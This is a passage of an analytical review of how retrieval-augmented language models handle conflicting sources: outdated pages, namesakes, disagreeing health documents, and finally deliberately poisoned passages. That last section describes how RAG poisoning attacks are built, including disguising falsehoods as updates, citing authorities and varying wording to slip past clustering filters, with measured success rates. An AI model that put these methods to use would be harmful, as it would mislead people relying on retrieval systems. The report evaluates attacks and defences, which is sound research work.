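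The evidence on relevance covers more types of conflict. ConflictBank's more specific questions include temporal and semantic conflicts, and Wan and colleagues' real web pages include some of both. One pair of pages disagrees about whether coral snakes live in Africa because the name covers different groups of snakes, and another disagrees about the Florida panther because its numbers have recovered. But the win rates don't separate these cases from false claims. Schuster and colleagues tested source labels on contradictory facts about a single fictional subject, so their results don't cover temporal or semantic conflicts.

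The comparisons of base and tuned models and the tests of phrasing use only false claims, so applying their results to outdated pages or namesakes is extrapolation. Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for facts changing over time, and they propose running their tests on ConflictBank next.

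## Tests with real outdated pages, namesakes and contradictory sources

Language models wrote most of the passages in the experiments described so far, under instructions to support a chosen answer. Retrieval systems mostly fetch text that people wrote for other purposes. This text may be thousands of words long, mention both an old answer and a new one, or refer to Michael Jordan without making clear which one. Several research teams have therefore used old versions of Wikipedia articles, superseded official guidance and Google results. Models adopt outdated claims from such material, but how often depends on the instructions and on whether the prompt also contains a newer passage. None of these studies reports separate, comparable rates for falsehoods, outdated claims and namesakes.

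### The two directions of staleness

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Jordan Harris, an ice hockey player. His Wikipedia page listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. A model trained before the move may have learned Columbus, and a page from late 2025 would correct it. A model trained later may have learned Boston, and a page from 2024 could lead it to give an outdated answer. If the question is about his current team, the model should adopt the page's answer in the first case but not in the second, and the memorization ratio doesn't distinguish between them.

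Developers use retrieval largely for the first case. Some facts in Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar's tests also belong to it, because they changed after training. Models' memories lag behind events. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked 12 models about medical recommendations that had been standard until official guidance changed. All 12 did nearly perfectly on changes from years before their training. On recent changes, accuracy was 61 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, 76 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The two sets had different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

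The best evidence that an up-to-date passage corrects a model's outdated knowledge comes from a baseline for the main experiment in *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and extracted the sentences that had changed. They then used a small language model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs checked by annotators, to remove edits that did not change a fact. Other models wrote a question about each remaining change, with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, each with the old and new sentences as evidence.

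Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt included the current date and the date when each passage was last modified, and told the model to prioritise the newest information. With the current passage and two irrelevant ones in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly, Llama 3.1 8B 89 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B 77 per cent. Llama 3.1's training data reportedly end in December 2023, so for anything that changed in the second half of 2024, the Llama models could at best have memorised an older answer. They still usually gave the new one. Qwen gave no clear answer to 19 per cent of the questions and a wrong answer to 4 per cent, so most of its failures were not outdated answers either.

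### An outdated statement against a correct memory

Ahmed and colleagues mainly studied the opposite case, in which the model knows the current answer and the passage is outdated. They collected 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The team calls the resulting errors "poisoning", although nobody planted the outdated statements and all of them were once correct.

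The statements come from dated official sources, but each "document" the models saw was a single line with a year and a recommendation. A real guideline would also contain reasons, exceptions and details that might make its age more obvious or its advice more persuasive.

For each model, the team kept only the questions it answered correctly without a passage. They then added the outdated line and counted how often the model stopped giving the current answer. This count includes answers that became unclear, so the figures cover slightly more than the cases where the model gave the outdated answer. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

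When the line had a neutral label, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015", a Llama model lost 16 of its 53 correct answers (30 per cent) and a Qwen model lost 19 of 51 (37 per cent). When the team added an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the losses rose to 35 (66 per cent) and 38 (75 per cent).

The instruction makes the higher figures harder to interpret as errors, since a model that gave the outdated answer was following the prompt. The same instruction was used for the results in the abstract, which range from 17 to 91 per cent across four open models and four subjects. Medicine had the highest rates, with 91 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and 85 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B, while the rates for software were between 17 and 35 per cent. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, probably under the same instruction. The figures of 30 and 37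 per cent are more relevant to a system with neutral instructions, but each is based on only about 50 questions.

Even so, the neutral figures are far below the 92 per cent rate at which Llama 2 70B adopted ConflictBank's passages about the future. Real outdated claims may be less persuasive than invented ones, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. ConflictBank used fluent passages of several hundred words, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that such passages persuade models more than a single sentence does. Ahmed and colleagues also let models answer in two or three sentences, so a model could mention that a recommendation had changed.

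The same models followed a line giving the current recommendation in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. In many of these trials the model may already have known the current answer, so the result is weaker evidence of learning from a fresh passage than it seems.

### Old and new versions in the same prompt

A search often returns both an old page and a new one. Ouyang and colleagues reproduced this by putting the current and the outdated sentence in one prompt, along with irrelevant passages on similar subjects. The table compares two prompts with seven passages each. Both contain the current passage, but in the second an outdated passage replaces an irrelevant one. The remaining answers were unclear or expressed uncertainty.

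| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.9% | 4.6% | 54.3% | 20.9% |

One outdated passage more than tripled the share of wrong answers for all three models. But the models still gave the current answer far more often than a wrong one, even though their memories were more likely to match the outdated passage. In ConflictBank, models given two passages tended to favor the one that matched their memory. Here, the dates and the instruction to prefer new information seem to have outweighed that tendency.

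The order of the passages mattered at least as much. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90 per cent of the time when the current one came first and 75 per cent when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the current passage last, at 70 per cent, than with it first, at 42 per cent. This difference between models on the same task makes it more plausible that the choice of model explains why ConflictBank found a preference for the last passage and ContextConflict found one for the first.

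Qwen did worst when the newest passage came first and five irrelevant passages were included, giving more wrong answers (41 per cent) than right ones (38 per cent). Ouyang and colleagues add a point for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong answer, so Qwen scored lower here than a model that always replied "I don't know" would have.

The models usually faced this choice, because the search engine's top five results included the current version for 87 per cent of questions and the outdated version for 88 per cent. When the team ranked older documents lower, the outdated version appeared for only 50 per cent of questions, but the current version also fell to 70 per cent. With this search engine and the time-aware prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's share of right answers exceeded its share of wrong ones by 51.7 percentage points. The difficulty is partly artificial, because two versions of one article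 share nearly all their words. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated pages on the web come from many places and differ more from each other.

They also tested whether each model recognized the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B got both right, 4 per cent of its answers to the original question were wrong. When it got both wrong, 73 per cent were. Detection therefore predicted adoption much better than in MisBench, where models adopted answers from the kind of passage they had usually flagged. This may be partly because some questions were hard on both tests. When the model recognized only the outdated passage, it still answered wrongly 36 per cent of the time.

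Studies based on Wikipedia edits may also mix temporal conflicts with misinformation conflicts, because an editor may be updating a sentence that was once true or correcting a mistake. Oh and colleagues note that they don't know how many of the edits in their data are corrections, and the same uncertainty applies to HoH.

### Dates that models use and misuse

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models take account of when a claim applies by keeping the outdated statement the same and changing the date of the question. For 50 reversals with a known end date, they dated the question once before the change and once after it. A model that used the dates perfectly would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second.

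The date alone made little difference. But when the prompt also included the date the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched answers correctly on all 50 items. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 47 items when the end date was in a sentence and on all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller versions of both models improved less.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a clear rule about validity but do not infer one from ordinary dates. This conclusion is a little harsh. If a recommendation dates from 2015 and the question from 2025, the dates do not show whether anyone withdrew the recommendation in between. A reader would have to know that from elsewhere or guess from how quickly the field changes.

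The team then altered information inside the model, which Yang and colleagues' probes for conflict could not do. They copied the hidden state at the question's date from the prompt where the old statement was still valid into the prompt where it was outdated. This moved the difference between the two answers' raw scores by 7.8 in Llama 3.1 70B, which multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500, and by 23.1 in Qwen2.5 72B. Copying the hidden state at the source's date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the difference by 0.04 or less. The model's answer therefore depended on the altered information. The team used at most 20 items per model, all chosen because the model already responded to the date correctly. The attention heads involved also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so they seem to do comparison in general.

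Models can also use a date that has no bearing on the answer. Oh and colleagues studied the collection date, which records when a program fetched a page. An old page fetched this morning is still old. Their prompts contained two real versions of a Wikipedia article with the date of each revision, and a question about a particular day after both revisions. Only the collection dates changed:

| Version of Jordan Harris's page | Collection date in prompt A | Collection date in prompt B |
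|---|---|---|
| August 2024, Columbus Blue Jackets | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| July 2025, Boston Bruins | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

Harris's team on 16 July 2025 is Boston in both prompts. Yet across 595 pages, five open models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the same collection date as the question. Accuracy fell from 77 to 28 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B and from 51 to 4 per cent for Phi-4. The models gave the older answer 38 to 50 percentage points more often. Answers had to match a reference exactly, so some may have been marked wrong for their wording, but the rise in older answers rules that out as the main cause of the drop.

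A preference for the page the program collected first could not explain the whole effect. When the team used the day before the question instead of the day after, the losses were still 29 to 40 points. When the models were told not to choose by collection date, the losses on another 128 pages were still 38 to 51 points. The losses exceeded 90 points with invented records, which the models could not answer from memory. The models seem to have matched the date in the question to a similar date beside a passage, much as ConflictBank's models could have matched "American writer" to the same words in a passage.

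Oh and colleagues chose these collection dates to expose the problem. When both dates were months after the question, swapping them changed accuracy by 6 points or less. They found similarly small effects on pages from *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), another set of questions about evolving facts. The only genuine collection date in the study was at least 178 days after the dates in the questions. Showing it for both versions lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 points compared with leaving the date out, a statistically clear loss in three of the five models.

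The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did much better. Exchanging the dates on the 128 real pages changed their accuracy by no more than 2.3 points, which could be chance. They had memorised few of these facts, since without passages Astra answered only 22 per cent of the questions and Fable 8 per cent, even at high effort. Both models always reason before answering, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences. Reasoning reduced Qwen3.5 35B's loss from 30 to 11 points, but Nemotron 3 Nano lost 52 points despite reasoning.

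Without useful dates, a model could still take into account whether the fact is the kind that changes. An old page is a poor source for a player's current team but a good one for his birthplace. *MuLan* (2024) found that probes could identify which facts change over time from a model's internal states. It also found consistent differences in how models update the two kinds of fact. This suggests that the information is available, but not that models use it to judge an old page. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* found that the results also depend on the dataset.

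### Pages about different people with the same name

Wikipedia's disambiguation pages list people, places and things that share a name. For *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) used these pages to build 36,098 questions, each with extracts of about 100 words on two or more namesakes. One question is "In which state was Judge Day born?" Three judges of that name came from Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. Language models wrote the questions and picked out the answers, but the extracts are ordinary Wikipedia text from 2018.

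Lee and colleagues want a response to cover everyone in the extracts and match each answer to the right person. They sort responses into five types, which the table illustrates with another of their examples, "When is ACL 2024?" ACL could mean a computational linguistics conference in August or the Austin City Limits music festival in October.

| Type of response | What it would contain |
|---|---|
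| Complete | both dates, each with the name of its event |
| Partial | one date with the name of its event |
| Ambiguous | one date without saying which event it is for |
| Merged | both dates without saying which is which |
| No answer | neither date |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 gave a complete response, covering everyone with the name, to about 38 per cent of the questions, and Mistral 7B to about 33 per cent. Worked examples raised these figures to 58 and 43 per cent. Lee and colleagues report that the models often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people. Models also sometimes picked one person, but the five response types don't show whether they picked the most famous.

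Lee and colleagues think that merging namesakes is the worst of these failures because it can mislead a reader. If one namesake is much better known than the others, they think a short answer about that person may be more useful than no answer.

Their automatic scoring checks whether each name and each answer appears in the response, but not whether they are correctly paired. A response that swapped the birthplaces of two judges would count as complete. The team found no such case in 600 responses they inspected. ContextConflict's measure of how evenly a summary covers namesakes has the same weakness.

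*Who's Who* (2024) introduced WhoQA, which groups Wikipedia subjects with the same name. Each question is about a property that all subjects in a group have, such as occupation or date of birth. Each property has five question templates, and the expected response is the full set of distinct answers. Because the same question applies to every namesake, accurate pages about two of them can conflict.

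The rates of incomplete answers in AmbigDocs and WhoQA cannot confirm or contradict ConflictBank's memorization ratio of 4 per cent for semantic conflicts, because the tasks differ. ConflictBank made the model choose between two answers, whereas a model fails AmbigDocs or WhoQA by leaving people out or by not saying who is who.

RAMDocs, a 2025 dataset by Wang and colleagues, adds machine-written misinformation and irrelevant passages to the namesakes in AmbigDocs, and varies the number of sources as a real search would, according to Cattan and colleagues. The combination creates a problem that neither namesakes nor misinformation poses alone. If two pages name different universities for two Michael Jordans and a third page names another university, the third page could be about a third man or wrong about one of the first two. A model that lists every answer will include the falsehood, while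 a model that gives only the majority answer may leave out a less famous person.

### What Google results contain

Cattan and colleagues' dataset, CONFLICTS, is the closest of these to ordinary web search. It contains 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results per question. Two annotators trained in linguistics read the results for each question and labelled the kind of conflict, and a third reviewed their decision.

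| Label | Questions |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Complementary information | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

The team chose questions from collections likely to produce conflicts, so these are not the proportions in everyday searches. Even in this sample, the annotators found only five cases of misinformation, and outdated pages were twelve times as common. Most experiments on knowledge conflicts, however, use false passages.

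Five questions are too few to measure how models respond to misinformation, and Cattan and colleagues scored them together with the outdated-information questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on and a standard prompt, responded in the expected way to 74.2 per cent of the combined group. This score doesn't show how many of the five misinformation questions the model got right, so its score on outdated information alone could be anywhere from about 72 per cent (if it got all five right) to about 80 per cent (if it got none right).

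The model did better on complementary information, at 83.3 per cent. This figure can't serve as a rate for semantic conflicts, because the category includes names and abbreviations with several meanings but also questions such as whether public transport is faster than driving, where the answer depends on the city.

When Cattan and colleagues examined a sample of the failures, they found that models often hedged on questions with outdated sources, expressing uncertainty or listing several possible answers, instead of adopting an outdated answer. One example is the question of how many people have visited the International Space Station. A weak response reports 258 people as of May 2022 and adds that other sources give more than 260. A good response gives 279 as of March 2024 and identifies the other numbers as older.

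For questions with a single right answer, Gemini included it in 90.8 per cent of its responses. Most of these questions involve no conflict, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model found the current answer among outdated pages. It does suggest that the models usually had the right information and that many of their mistakes were in how they presented it.

The models were less reliable at detecting conflicts. When asked to name the kind of conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reasoning mode was right for 65.3 per cent of questions and GPT-4o for 59.2 per cent. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35 per cent. The models received publication dates where available, along with page titles and addresses, which many laboratory tests leave out.

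### Health documents that disagree

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on false claims in long documents. Its dataset contains 920 pairs of documents on 81 yes-or-no health questions, and the documents average 2,347 words. The two documents in each pair support opposite answers, and scientific evidence determines which answer is correct. Prompts that included documents instructed the models to answer from them.

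| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |

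In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was wrong 35.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained only the incorrect document. In ConflictBank's small test, the same model chose the false answer in about 95 per cent of the counted cases. The gap is surprising because Zhang and colleagues included questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a document, which should have raised its error rate. Models may know more about common health questions than about obscure people in Wikidata, and a long document may state its conclusion less plainly than a passage written to support a particular answer. Either difference could explain the gap, so these results do not show that models resist a text because a human wrote it.

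GPT-4o did better with two contradictory documents than with none, and it did better when the correct one came first. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse with contradictory documents than with none. The paper states that this was true of all models, but it was not true of GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that further training on medical text helps models resist incorrect documents, and two of the three model pairs support this. Meditron3 8B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 60.8 per cent, compared with 37.8 per cent for the original. In the smallest pair, where each model has 1 billion parameters, the medical model scored 35.2 per cent and the other 26.0 per cent. But the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 41.5 per cent, well below the original's 54.7 per cent.

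The labels are less clear-cut than those in ConflictBank. For example, the answer labeled correct for whether coffee can help people lose weight is yes, because a review of studies found that caffeine "might promote" weight reduction. A document that dismisses the idea is labeled incorrect, though many doctors would probably consider its advice reasonable. A document labeled incorrect could also have reflected the best evidence at the time it was written, which would make it outdated rather than misinformation.

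### Errors in public assistants

Ouyang and colleagues point out that commercial systems with retrieval also give wrong answers because of outdated information. Individual errors show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often each kind of conflict misleads a model. People who publish screenshots of these errors usually have the assistant's answer but not the full text it retrieved, so if the assistant names a former minister as the current one, the error could come from an old page or from the model's own memory.

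Mistaken identity is just as hard to trace. When an assistant attributes one man's criminal conviction to another man of the same name, it may have mishandled a semantic conflict by combining two accurate pages, or it may have adopted misinformation by repeating a page that already contained the mistake.

People also tend to report errors that are obvious or embarrassing, and nobody counts the similar questions the assistant answered correctly. To calculate an error rate, an auditor would need a random sample of questions, the passages the assistant retrieved for each, and a label for every conflict in those passages.

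## Deliberately poisoned sources

A poisoned passage is planted by someone who wants the model to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question, whereas outdated pages and honest mistakes reach a prompt by accident. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection, in which the planted document contains instructions to the model, and from backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears. A poisoned passage needs no instructions or trigger because it works as false evidence, and the model fails by adopting its answer.

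Most poisoned passages create misinformation conflicts. Researchers have only begun to test whether attacks work better when the falsehood looks like a temporal or semantic conflict instead.

### Retrieval, then adoption

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The search program has to rank it among the few passages that go into the prompt, and the model then has to give the answer the passage contains. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer for the model to adopt.

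The chance of success is roughly the product of two probabilities:

success = probability of retrieval × probability of adoption once retrieved

In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both for four attacks. They planted one passage for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, let the search program retrieve five passages and averaged the results over five models. The systems had no special defence.

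| Attack | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| AuthChain | 73% | 51.5% | 37.6% |
| PARADOX | 80% | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| PURPOSE | 83% | 85.8% | 71.2% |

PoisonedRAG's passages almost always reached the prompt, but the models adopted only about half of their answers. PURPOSE's passages did not reach the prompt for 17 per cent of questions, yet the attack succeeded more often overall, at 72.0 per cent. That rate is slightly above the product of its retrieval and adoption rates because the models occasionally gave the chosen wrong answer even when the passage had not been retrieved.

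Both conditions assume that the passage is already in the collection. Anyone can publish a page on the open web. Wikipedia's editors may revert a false edit, but Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of its documents. Poisoning a company's private files would usually require an insider.

### From five planted passages to one

For their best-known result, Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 ordinary texts, and the system gave the simulated attacker's chosen answer 97 per cent of the time. The attacker could not see the collection, the search program's workings or the language model.

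A small share of poisoned text in the collection can be enough because the model reads only the passages retrieved into its prompt. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with five planted passages per question in a system that retrieved five, so poisoned text could fill every place. Without a defence, three open models gave the attacker's chosen answer to between 89 and 91 per cent of questions from HotpotQA.

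When Wang and colleagues planted only one PoisonedRAG passage per HotpotQA question, five models gave the attacker's chosen answer to between 49 and 60 per cent of the questions, even though the search found the passage every time. A single poisoned passage leaves room for four others, some of which may contain the right answer. That may explain some of the gap between the two teams' results, but the teams also used different models and scoring rules.

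*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that also needs only one document, and reported that on six models it succeeded much more often than earlier attacks. AuthChain did not keep that advantage in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On Natural Questions, the search missed 27 of AuthChain's 100 passages. When the search found a passage, models adopted its answer about as often as they adopted PoisonedRAG's.

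Success rates also depend on what counts as success. Earlier studies searched each response for the wrong answer and counted the attack as failed if the right answer appeared too. Wang and colleagues give an example of the problem with this rule. Asked when the first underwater cable was laid beneath the English Channel, one system replied that both 1850, the reference answer, and 1851, the planted one, were correct, depending on what "laid" meant. The earlier rule would count this as a failed attack, even though the passage had led the system to present a false answer as correct. Wang and colleagues therefore used a language model to classify the responses, and its labels matched human ones on 293 of 300. Unless stated otherwise, the PURPOSE figures here count only responses that supported the wrong answer alone.

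The prompt's instructions affect how a model responds to poisoned passages, as they do for other conflicts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which covers 13 attacks and seven defences, tells the model to answer from the supplied texts and give only the final answer. A model that noticed a contradiction would have to break these instructions to mention it.

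### A falsehood presented as an update

PURPOSE, from August 2026, is designed to keep a poisoned passage from looking like a contradiction. In the paper's example, the question is who runs Apple. A plain contradiction would name someone other than Tim Cook as chief executive. PURPOSE's passage instead reports that Cook has stepped down and that this other person has succeeded him. This changes the current answer but can leave everything a model has learned about Cook's time in charge true.

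The poisoned passage is still misinformation, because it makes a false claim about the time the question concerns. But to a model it looks like the newer page in a temporal conflict, and the correct page looks outdated. A model that prefers the most recent source would then choose the poisoned passage.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions from each of three collections. They used a plain RAG system and three that try to resolve conflicts before answering. AstuteRAG compares the passages with what the model learned in training, FaithfulRAG uses what the model learned in training to check individual facts, and MADAM-RAG has copies of the model debate after being given different passages. If answers that treat both claims as plausible also count as successes, PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of the 45 combinations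 of model, question collection and conflict-resolving system. On average it beat the strongest rival by 9.7 percentage points.

This does not show that updates work better than contradictions. Each attack used its own wrong answers, and some wrong answers are easier to believe than others. The attacks also differed in style, length and use of authorities. One of the rivals, PARADOX, already describes the correct answer as outdated, so the comparison doesn't separate updates from contradictions.

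An appendix compares PURPOSE with a fourth rival attack, CorruptRAG-AK, whose text states that the old answer is outdated and that the latest data support the new one, without inventing an event to explain the change. In the plain RAG system, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more often than PURPOSE on all three question collections with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, which suggests that an elaborate story is not always necessary. With GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 91 per cent of the time and PURPOSE 67 per cent.

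A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of an update. Wang and colleagues built PURPOSE in stages and tested each version on the Natural Questions items, with DeepSeek-V3.2 answering the questions. The first version only asserts the wrong answer, and the second adds an invented event that would explain it.

| Version of the passage | Plain RAG | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
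|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 64% | 12% | 67% | 31% |
| With an invented event | 66% | 26% | 59% | 34% |
| With the event fitted to known facts | 65% | 28% | 63% | 35% |
| Rewritten to suit the question, citing unnamed authorities | 80% | 52% | 79% | 34% |
| With named authorities (full PURPOSE) | 82% | 58% | 80% | 39% |

Adding the event more than doubled the success rate against AstuteRAG. It made little difference in the plain system or against MADAM-RAG, and the rate against FaithfulRAG fell by 8 points. With 100 questions, chance could explain all of these changes except probably the increase against AstuteRAG. One would also expect the event to help against AstuteRAG, since that system prompts the model for what it learned in training and then checks for disagreement.

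The largest average gain came later, when the team rewrote the passage to suit the question and added unnamed authorities. Naming the authorities helped only a little more. The largest gain looks more like the relevance effect Wan and colleagues found in web pages than an effect of time. Fitting the event to known facts, the central idea of PURPOSE, added little by itself, though the team argues that the parts work together.

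The gain against AstuteRAG may not carry over to other models either. When GPT-5.2 answered the questions, the full PURPOSE attack succeeded on 9 of the 100 Natural Questions items, the same number as PoisonedRAG.

The team checked that its PURPOSE passages conflicted less with accepted facts than PoisonedRAG's. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated each passage from 0 for no conflict to 3 for direct conflict, with 1 meaning a coherent update. On Natural Questions, PURPOSE passages averaged 1.15 and PoisonedRAG passages 2.70. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also helped write the passages, so an independent judge would have been better, but the difference is large.

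Wang and colleagues found that PURPOSE was not consistently more successful on facts that can change, as it should have been if it worked because models mistook its claims for real changes. They sorted their 300 questions into 93 about changeable facts, 84 about fixed facts that new evidence might revise, and 123 about facts fixed by definition or scope. Against AstuteRAG on Natural Questions, when answers that accepted both claims counted as successes, PURPOSE succeeded on 34 per cent of the changeable facts, 39 per cent of the revisable ones and 40 per cent of the rest. In other settings, changeable facts were easier to attack.

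The word "update" is too broad, as the date of the Channel cable shows. A company can appoint a new chief executive, but the year in which a cable was laid cannot change. A passage that "updates" that year claims that historians were mistaken or had used the wrong definition, which does not resemble a temporal conflict as this report defines it. PURPOSE therefore provides some evidence that explaining a contradiction helps an attacker, at least against a system that checks for contradictions, but much weaker evidence that disguising the contradiction as a change over time helps.

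### False identities

An attacker could also invent another person with the same name, so that the passage would seem to be about someone the model has no conflicting memory of. None of the attacks that Wang and colleagues compare does this, and PURPOSE has no version with a false identity or description.

ConflictBank offers the closest evidence. In its experiment, Llama 2 70B adopted an answer about a different person with the same name somewhat more often than it adopted a plain falsehood. But the passages weren't written to get past a search program, and the questions didn't make clear which person they meant.

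The technique might not help an attacker much, because the passage causes harm only if it is mistaken for evidence about the real target. If the model replied that the science-fiction writer Anne Hathaway had won a Hugo, a reader interested in the actress would probably see the mistake. The attacker would want a description different enough to avoid contradiction but vague enough that the reader wouldn't notice the difference. Researchers could test this fairly by planting the same wrong answer with and without a new description, then checking whether the model's response mentioned the difference.

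### Several passages that differ

If an attacker plants several passages that are near copies, a filter can detect them as a group and remove them. A filter therefore adds a third probability to the product, the chance that a retrieved passage survives filtering.

Chen and colleagues' attack, published in September 2026, spreads a false answer across five passages that differ in style and argument. Four support the false answer directly. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer and reports a later or independent check that favours the false one. The team tested the attack on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, using three open models in a plain RAG system and in eight RAG systems with defences.

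On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 67.44 per cent of the time, averaged over all 27 combinations of model and system, compared with 53.37 per cent for PoisonedRAG. Nearly all of this gain came from the systems with defences. Against the plain system, both attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Against TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and discards suspicious groups, the attack succeeded 29.00 per cent of the time, compared with 2.33 per cent for PoisonedRAG.

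The advantage was smaller on Natural Questions, where the new attack averaged 60.63 per cent and PoisonedRAG averaged 54.11 per cent. The new attack did worse than PoisonedRAG in 9 of the 27 combinations. These figures are for an attacker with no access to the search program.

Variety seems to have helped mainly by getting passages past the filter. When Chen and colleagues stopped limiting the overlap in wording between passages, the share that survived the filter fell from 90.5 to 42.9 per cent. The attack's success rate fell from 43.6 to 26.5 per cent against the two systems that group passages, but hardly changed against the plain system. The varied passages may also have been more persuasive, but both attacks had success rates near 90 per cent against the plain system, leaving little room to detect a difference. Schuster and colleagues found that even an exact copy of a table could reverse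 a model's preference between sources, so an attack on a model without a filter may not need variety.

Replacing one of five passages that supported the wrong answer with a passage that casts doubt raised the attack's success rate by 7.3 percentage points, averaged over both question collections and all the systems. The number of passages stayed the same, so it can't explain the increase. Like PURPOSE, the passage that casts doubt gives the model a reason to set aside the correct evidence.

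### Collections with many bad documents

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) points out that documents can also deteriorate without an attacker. Its benchmark, RAGStress, dates from October 2026 and uses 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, each with a short reference document made for it. The language model Claude 3 Haiku produced 12 damaged versions of every document, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. Including the originals, the benchmark has 182,546 documents.

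A filter controls which versions the search program can find, so the same system can search a clean collection or one with a single kind of damage. "Factual corruption" replaces the right answer with a wrong option. "Contradiction" leaves the right answer in place and adds a claim that another option is correct. The table gives accuracy on 700 questions, and the results for damaged collections are averaged over the three levels of severity.

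| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 74.7% |

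The five models performed almost identically with clean documents, unsurprisingly, since each document states the right option and marks it with an asterisk. With factual corruption, all five did worse than with no documents. Qwen3 32B was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but 45 points less accurate than Opus under factual corruption. A model that knows more is evidently not always better at resisting false documents.

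The other two kinds of damage, wrong numbers and added off-topic text, lowered accuracy by 10 points or less. Both leave the right option marked as correct, so these results don't show that models can fix a wrong number.

This also affects the last column. The 95 per cent accuracy of Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of resistance than the share of damaged documents suggests. Yang, Ma and Du report that about 79 per cent of the documents retrieved from the mixed collection were damaged, but seven of the 13 versions of each document support only the right answer: the clean one, three with errors in numbers and three with irrelevant additions. Three others support both answers, and three support only the wrong one.

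RAGStress does not compare outdated documents with false ones. Yang, Ma and Du intend factual corruption to represent both outdated content and mistaken entries, but the substituted answers are wrong options from an exam. There is no reason to think that most of these were ever correct, and the benchmark does not give dates for when they were. The low accuracy under factual corruption is therefore evidence about misinformation. A comparison would need two documents for each question, identical except for the answer, which would be formerly correct in one and never correct in the other.

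### Planted falsehoods in deployed assistants

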